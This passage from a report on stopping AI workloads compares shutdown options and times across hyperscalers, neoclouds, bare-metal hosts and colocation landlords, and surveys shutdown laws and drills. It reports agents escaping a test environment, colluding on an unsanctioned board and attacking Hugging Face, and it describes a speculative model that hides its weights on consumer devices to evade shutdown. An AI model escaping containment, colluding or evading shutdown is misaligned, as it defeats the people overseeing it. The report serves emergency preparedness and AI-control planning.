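The other controls are slower or riskier. Turning off the cooling would eventually shut the servers down, but it could damage them and overheat other tenants' equipment. Locking the doors doesn't stop remote logins, and it would keep out the tenant's own technicians, who might be trying to turn the machines off. Disconnecting the tenant's cables to telecom companies isolates the servers, provided the landlord manages all of those cables.

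Colocation contracts commonly let the landlord cut power at once if a tenant's equipment endangers people or the building, but require notice and time to pay before it cuts power over an unpaid bill. A model attacking computers elsewhere doesn't endanger the building, so the landlord would need another ground, such as a ban on illegal use or a court order. It would have little chance of checking an accusation of such an attack, because it can see how much power the machines use but not what they are computing. In many places the law also limits when a landlord can shut out a business tenant without going to court.

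Colocation landlords are a poor choice for deciding whether to stop an AI job, but they can be a good last resort for carrying out someone else's decision.

### When a developer rents from a cloud that rents the building

Suppose a developer rents 4,096 servers from a neocloud, which leases a hall from a landlord. The landlord owes notice to the neocloud, but it has no contract with the developer and may not know the developer's name. The neocloud owes the developer notice but may not be able to cut the power itself.

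Sending an urgent request to the wrong company loses time. If each company needs half an hour to find the right person and pass the request on, a call to the landlord takes an hour to reach the developer through the neocloud, and only the developer can stop the job gently. The best first call is usually to the neocloud, which can turn off the servers and knows which customer is using them. The landlord can't stop the job alone if the neocloud also has servers in another building and the developer's scheduler can move the work there.

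Hyperscalers' contracts try to make customers enforce rules on their own users. If an AWS customer learns that one of its users has committed a violation, it must suspend that user immediately. Google requires companies that mainly host other people's content to publish rules, accept complaints and review them promptly. When Google suspended Railway, the programs of Railway's users went offline, even though their contract for that hosting was with Railway and not Google. A platform like Railway usually has to act against individual users itself, because the hyperscaler may see only the machines that the users share.

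Resellers can also suspend customers. According to Google Cloud, a reseller sets its customers' terms of use and must explain any suspension it imposes, and the customer must work with the reseller to lift it. Google can suspend these customers itself, though it says this is rare. In July 2026, Google clarified its partner terms on potential abuse by "non-TOS customers", presumably those who buy through a partner and never accept Google's terms of service.

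### Rackspace closes a whole platform

A provider can also stop every customer's workloads by closing the service. Rackspace plans to close Spot, its managed Kubernetes platform, on 8 December 2026, according to *Rackspace Spot Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026).

The closure follows a break-in on 17 November, when somebody used leaked credentials to get into customers' clusters, read the passwords and keys stored there, and start unauthorized programs. *Rackspace Spot Breach Let Hackers Read Customer Kubernetes Secrets* (Faisal, 2026) reported this from a notice that BleepingComputer had obtained. The access lasted from about 00:20 to 22:00 UTC. Rackspace learned of it from a customer the next day, at least 23 hours and 40 minutes after it began and after it had ended.

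Rackspace contained the intrusion, restored service, and told affected customers to replace every credential stored in their clusters. The planned shutdown was public by 25 November (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach*), and customers had 13 days from that date to leave.

The largest providers commit to much longer notice in their contracts. AWS and Google both promise 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, with exceptions that include security risks. When an exception applies, AWS must still give as much notice as is reasonably practicable. Equinix ended its bare-metal service, Metal, on a planned schedule. It issued the last bills in July 2026, for use in June, and is keeping the billing console open until 31 December.

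Closing a platform is a bad way to stop a harmful workload. The closure comes three weeks after the break-in, to give customers time to move their programs elsewhere. A customer who copies a whole cluster to a new provider could copy the intruder's program too. The emergency measures are revoking credentials and removing the unauthorized programs. The closure only ensures that nobody keeps running programs on the old platform afterwards.

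### The fastest stop at each kind of provider

The times below for bare metal and colocation are estimates, measured from when staff have permission to act. Notice periods are listed with emergencies first and ordinary breaches second.

| Provider type | Fastest stop available | Who must act | Notice owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Suspending the account, which stopped Railway's machines at Google within minutes; at AWS, also terminating the machines | The provider's staff or its automated systems | Little or none in an emergency; 24 hours at Google for some breaches, "reasonable" notice at Microsoft |
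| Neocloud | Turning off the tenant's servers by remote control, probably within minutes | The neocloud's operations staff | Whatever the negotiated contract requires |
| Bare-metal host | Forced power-off through the management controllers, seconds for one server and minutes for thousands | The host's staff, with technicians for servers that don't respond | Depends on the contract |
| Colocation landlord | Opening the breakers on both feeds, probably minutes if staff are on site | The landlord's staff in the building | Commonly none if there is physical danger, otherwise notice and time to fix the problem |
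| Cloud in a rented building | Turning off the servers by remote control, with the breakers as a fallback | The cloud's staff first, then the landlord's | Separate notice under each contract |

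## How long a full stop takes from alarm to confirmation

A contract can let a provider stop a customer's job at once, but the job keeps running while staff trace the alarm, make a decision and send the commands. The period from the first unwanted action to proof that the job has stopped is

detection + decision + issuing + slowest parallel step + confirmation.

The time to stop a workload includes everything after detection. A provider can revoke credentials, disable an encryption key and terminate machines at the same time, so together these steps take only as long as the slowest one.

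In the tables, "documented" times come from providers' guides and published limits, "measured" times come from real incidents, and "assumed" times are illustrations.

### How long trouble goes unnoticed

Detection has taken anywhere from two minutes to almost a day in recent cloud incidents.

| Incident | Time before anyone noticed (measured) | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's malformed policy record, June 2025 | 2 minutes at most | Google's engineers |
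| Google's faulty change to Spot VMs, May 2025 | 45 minutes | Google's engineers |
| Theft of a Gemini key, April 2026 | Just over 40 minutes | Google's software |
| Break-in at Rackspace Spot, November 2026 | At least 23 hours 40 minutes | A customer |

Google's two faults were easy to notice because they disrupted customers' requests. An AI system misusing its developer's machines would probably be harder to notice, like the Rackspace intruder, because its job would run normally under valid credentials.

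In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 had joined the attack, so stopping one of them would have left nearly all of it running.

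In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues point out that detection depends on pre-release tests and on developers' own monitoring. A model may behave differently in tests than in use. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

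### One customer in one account

Suppose an alarm goes off about a training job on 4,096 eight-GPU machines in one AWS account and region.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the alarm to its cause | 9 minutes | Measured at Railway, for a different problem |
| Decide to stop the job | 30 minutes | Assumed |
| Block new machines and send the termination requests | 3 minutes | Documented limits, with requests in batches |
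| Wait for the machines to shut down | 5 minutes | Documented as a few minutes |
| Check that nothing is running | 15 minutes | Assumed |
| **Total** | **62 minutes** | |

The decision takes 30 minutes, almost half of the total, even if a senior person answers the phone and doesn't wait for a lawyer. If changes spread at normal speed, revoking credentials and disabling the key both finish while the machines are being terminated. Terminating the machines twice as fast would save only four minutes.

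If two on-call engineers had the authority to stop the job and took two minutes to agree, the total would fall to 34 minutes, and confirmation would become the longest stage. If the provider took four days to decide, as Microsoft apparently did with Nayara, the other stages would add about half an hour.

If one stuck machine took three hours to shut down, the total would rise to almost four hours, although a synchronous training run would have stalled long before then.

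Detection can take longer than everything that follows it. If the problem had gone unnoticed for as long as the Rackspace break-in did, detection would account for about 96 percent of the total time.

### One customer at three providers

Now suppose the developer trains on 4,096 bare-metal servers at a neocloud, serves users from 400 machines at AWS, and runs a smaller inference service at Google Cloud. Somebody traces the alarm to the developer in nine minutes, then contacts all three providers at once.

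| Stage | Neocloud | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right person | 30 min, assumed | 30 min, assumed | 30 min, assumed |
| Decide | 4 hours, assumed | 30 min, assumed | 30 min, assumed |
| Issue the commands and stop the machines | 7 min, assumed | 5 min, documented | At most 19 min, measured at Railway |
| **Subtotal** | **4 h 37 min** | **1 h 5 min** | **1 h 19 min** |

This estimate allows the neocloud more time to decide because it depends on a few large tenants and may want to talk to its lenders. If the three companies then take an assumed hour to compare their findings, the full stop takes 5 hours and 46 minutes, more than two-thirds of which is the neocloud's decision. Contacting the providers one after another would raise the total to 8 hours and 10 minutes.

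If Google treated the case as an ordinary breach and waited the 24 hours in its 2025 terms, the full stop would take about 26 hours. Whoever calls Google should therefore explain why the case is an emergency.

If providers stop at different times, work can also move to one that is still running. AWS would finish about three and a half hours before the neocloud, and in that time the developer's software could restart the AWS inference service on the neocloud's servers. Each provider should therefore block new machines and large outgoing transfers as soon as it gets the call, and decide about the running job afterwards. If blocking took 10 minutes, all three would have their blocks in place 49 minutes after the alarm.

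Heim and colleagues worry that developers could split their work among providers to avoid regulation. They recommend that providers report large workloads in a standard form, so that someone can add up a developer's work across providers. The reports would also help in an emergency, because whoever was coordinating the stop would know which companies to call.

### A provider whose control plane is failing

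Suppose the alarm from the one-account case had come at 2:24 a.m. during AWS's October 2025 outage, when the last server leases had lapsed. AWS could either have waited for the leases to return or turned the servers off through separate management hardware, if its servers allow that.

| Stage | Wait for the control plane | Turn the servers off directly |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the alarm | 9 min, measured | 9 min, measured |
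| Decide | 30 min, assumed | 30 min, assumed |
| Wait for the leases to return at 5:28 a.m. | 2 h 25 min, measured | None |
| Issue the commands and stop the machines | 8 min, documented | 7 min, assumed |
| Send technicians to servers that don't respond | None | 30 min, assumed |
| Confirm | 15 min, assumed | 30 min, assumed |
| **Total** | **3 h 27 min** | **1 h 46 min** |

Waiting for the control plane takes up 70 percent of the first total. The wait might have been longer, because AWS kept limiting requests until the afternoon.

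Turning the servers off directly is faster but harder to confirm, because staff would have to check the hardware instead of AWS's records. During an outage nobody knows when the control plane will recover, so a provider should decide in advance how long to wait before cutting the power.

### Proving that no copy is still running

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The list of machines in the account | No machine is running or starting | The customer's other accounts, and recent changes if the control plane is failing |
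| The scheduler's queue | No job is waiting to restart | Schedulers at other providers |
| Power readings inside the hall | The customer's servers are off | Servers that nobody has linked to the customer |
| An alarm on a key awaiting deletion | Somebody is trying to load the locked weights | Copies under a different key or none |

These checks can show that a particular customer's job has stopped in a particular place, but showing that a model isn't running anywhere is much harder. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, but wrote in 2024 that providers could not yet cut off a particular model without seeing customers' code or data. If a thief runs stolen weights from another account, the provider can't readily tell that account from any other customer using GPUs.

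Random inspections would help only if they were extensive. Suppose a provider has 100,000 GPU servers, a hidden copy of a model occupies four of them, and inspectors could recognize the weights if they looked. Checking 10 percent of the servers would find the copy about a third of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, inspectors would need to check about 53 percent.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest tracing a rogue AI system through its internet address or by recognizing text it has written. They think shutting it down would be fairly straightforward if it is confined to data centers, but they aren't sure anyone could stop it if it has spread to personal computers.

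A copy might also lie dormant. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a system that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, with a program that watches the news and restarts the model once emergency measures relax. This scenario is speculative, and the paper notes that the restarted model would run very slowly. But even an ordinary scheduler can restart a job days later, so a provider should keep its blocks in place after the first clean check and then check again.

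An honest confirmation would therefore include its limits. A provider could state that as of 3 p.m. no machine in the listed accounts was running, no job was waiting, and the listed copies of the weights were locked, but it could not honestly promise that no other copies existed.

### What researchers ask of providers

| Proposal | What it asks for | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues, 2024 | Providers identify customers, keep records, verify large workloads, and slow or cut off those who break the rules | "Promptly" |
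| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | Providers check identities strictly, and authorities can find and shut down AI hardware | "Rapidly" |
| Somani and colleagues, 2025 | Developers prepare containment and practice it, and governments track computing resources | "Rapid" |
| Gruetzemacher, 2026 | Automatic shutdowns for accidents, and authorized steps of increasing severity against a hostile system | Automatic for accidents |

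None of these proposals gives a time in minutes or hours in its main recommendations. This is a weakness, because a provider that took a week could still argue that it had acted promptly.

Heim and colleagues propose giving providers milder options than a full cutoff, such as reducing a customer's computing power while they investigate. Slowing a suspicious job requires less certainty than stopping it, so a provider could probably decide sooner.

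Gruetzemacher sorts responses by how much they disrupt. Class 0 affects at most a single data center, Class 1 can shut down whole cloud regions or networks, and Class 2 cuts power or industrial production. As a rule of thumb, officials should move up a class only when the incident is about as damaging as the response would be. All three worked cases above are in or near Class 0, so by this rule fairly modest evidence should be enough to act.

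The automatic shutdowns would work like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Gruetzemacher wants them to fail safe, so that the system disconnects if someone compromises the mechanism. Google has promised the opposite for its Service Control checks, which are meant to let requests through when they fail. The two approaches are compatible if Google keeps a short list of emergency blocks in force during a failure and lets everything else through.

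### What the law requires

California came close to requiring providers to be able to shut down customers' workloads. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered anyone operating a cluster with very fast links between its machines and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. If a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", the operator would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the resources that customer was using to train or run models. A covered model was generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. A cluster of the minimum size would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

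The bill had no deadline for the shutdown. It required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the clause on cluster operators had no such requirement. The civil penalty for an operator's first violation was at most $50,000, which was 0.05 percent of the minimum cost of a covered training run. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the operators' duty as covering resources used for training, while the bill that passed also covered running a model.

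Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered large, expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and he warned of a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). These objections concern the bill's scope and have little bearing on whether cluster operators should be able to stop a customer quickly.

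*California Senate Bill 53* (California Legislature, 2025), passed a year later, is in force but has no equivalent duty for cloud providers. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), it includes a system for reporting critical safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and civil penalties. These incidents include loss of control, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies to assess and reduce that risk (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, 2025). The California law and the EU code both apply to AI developers. The Texas law on disconnecting data centers covers only their grid supply.

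Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from such technology. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, suspend particular users and shut the model down. The bill would not cover a cloud provider that only rents out GPUs, but it might cover one that sells access to hosted models.

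The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so it would have to disable their encryption key rather than destroy it. It would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify this through audits, usage data, inspections or forensic work. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

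The verification step is the bill's best feature because it treats confirmation as a separate job for someone other than the company. The lack of a deadline is harder to defend. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 a little over four and a half hours after a written order, so Congress has at least one real case on which to base a deadline.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) said in August that he wanted the bill passed by the end of the year. If Congress does not pass it before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

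Newer proposals are less detailed. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes November 2026 recommendations from California for a power to order immediate shutdowns. It also describes an outline of a federal SAFE AI Act with emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Neither was law when the article appeared on 23 November, and according to the article, nobody has defined the evidence that would justify an order. Without that definition, the decision stage could take longer than all the other stages combined.

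### Error, abuse and attack

The most practical objection to fast shutdowns is that providers will make mistakes. If a monitor checked a 32,768-GPU cluster every hour and raised a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, false alarms would stop the cluster about nine times a year. If each stop lasted an hour, the stops would waste about 295,000 GPU-hours a year, plus any work done since the last checkpoint before each stop. A person should therefore approve a full stop unless the evidence is very strong.

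Officials could also abuse the power or use it carelessly. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the Fable 5 order exposed enormous government power with no coherent legal standard for using it. Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) calls it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

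Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of a shutdown order and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the shutdown would continue in the meantime, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Five idle days on 32,768 GPUs would waste about 3.9 million GPU-hours. Requiring officials to justify the order to a judge within a day or two would be a better safeguard and wouldn't delay the shutdown.

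Attackers might take control of a shutdown mechanism. One proposal would put a license on each AI chip that a regulator has to renew, and the chip could stop working when the license expires. According to an account on Slashdot, the proposal acknowledges that criminals could target such a mechanism if it were badly implemented. The risk is much smaller for cloud providers' existing tools, because providers already use them every day and a shutdown law need not create another remote control.

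A cloud provider could suspend an account or cut power at the breakers even if a rogue AI had changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its controllers, because neither step depends on the customer's passwords. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with this scenario and dismisses it as science fiction. It would be harder to stop an AI that had taken over the provider's own management systems, which is a good reason to keep some controls that work only by hand.

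Terminating only the machines that run a dangerous model spares the provider's other customers, but it still cuts off the model's users, who may include hospitals or utilities. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider whether to require companies to be able to move such users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That works only if the company has prepared the replacement beforehand.

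### Rehearsing a stop

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers hold regular exercises, and Bureau of AI recommends a discussion exercise followed by a live drill where possible. The rehearsals described publicly so far, such as Google's power drills in London and AWS's "dry run" of a termination request, cover only parts of the process.

A full drill could use a harmless training job on about a hundred rented machines, with its scheduler still trying to restart it. The provider would raise a false alarm at an hour its staff didn't expect and record when each stage ended. A separate team would hide a second copy of the job in another account to test whether the people confirming the stop could find it. The published times would replace the assumed 30 minutes for a decision and 15 for confirmation.
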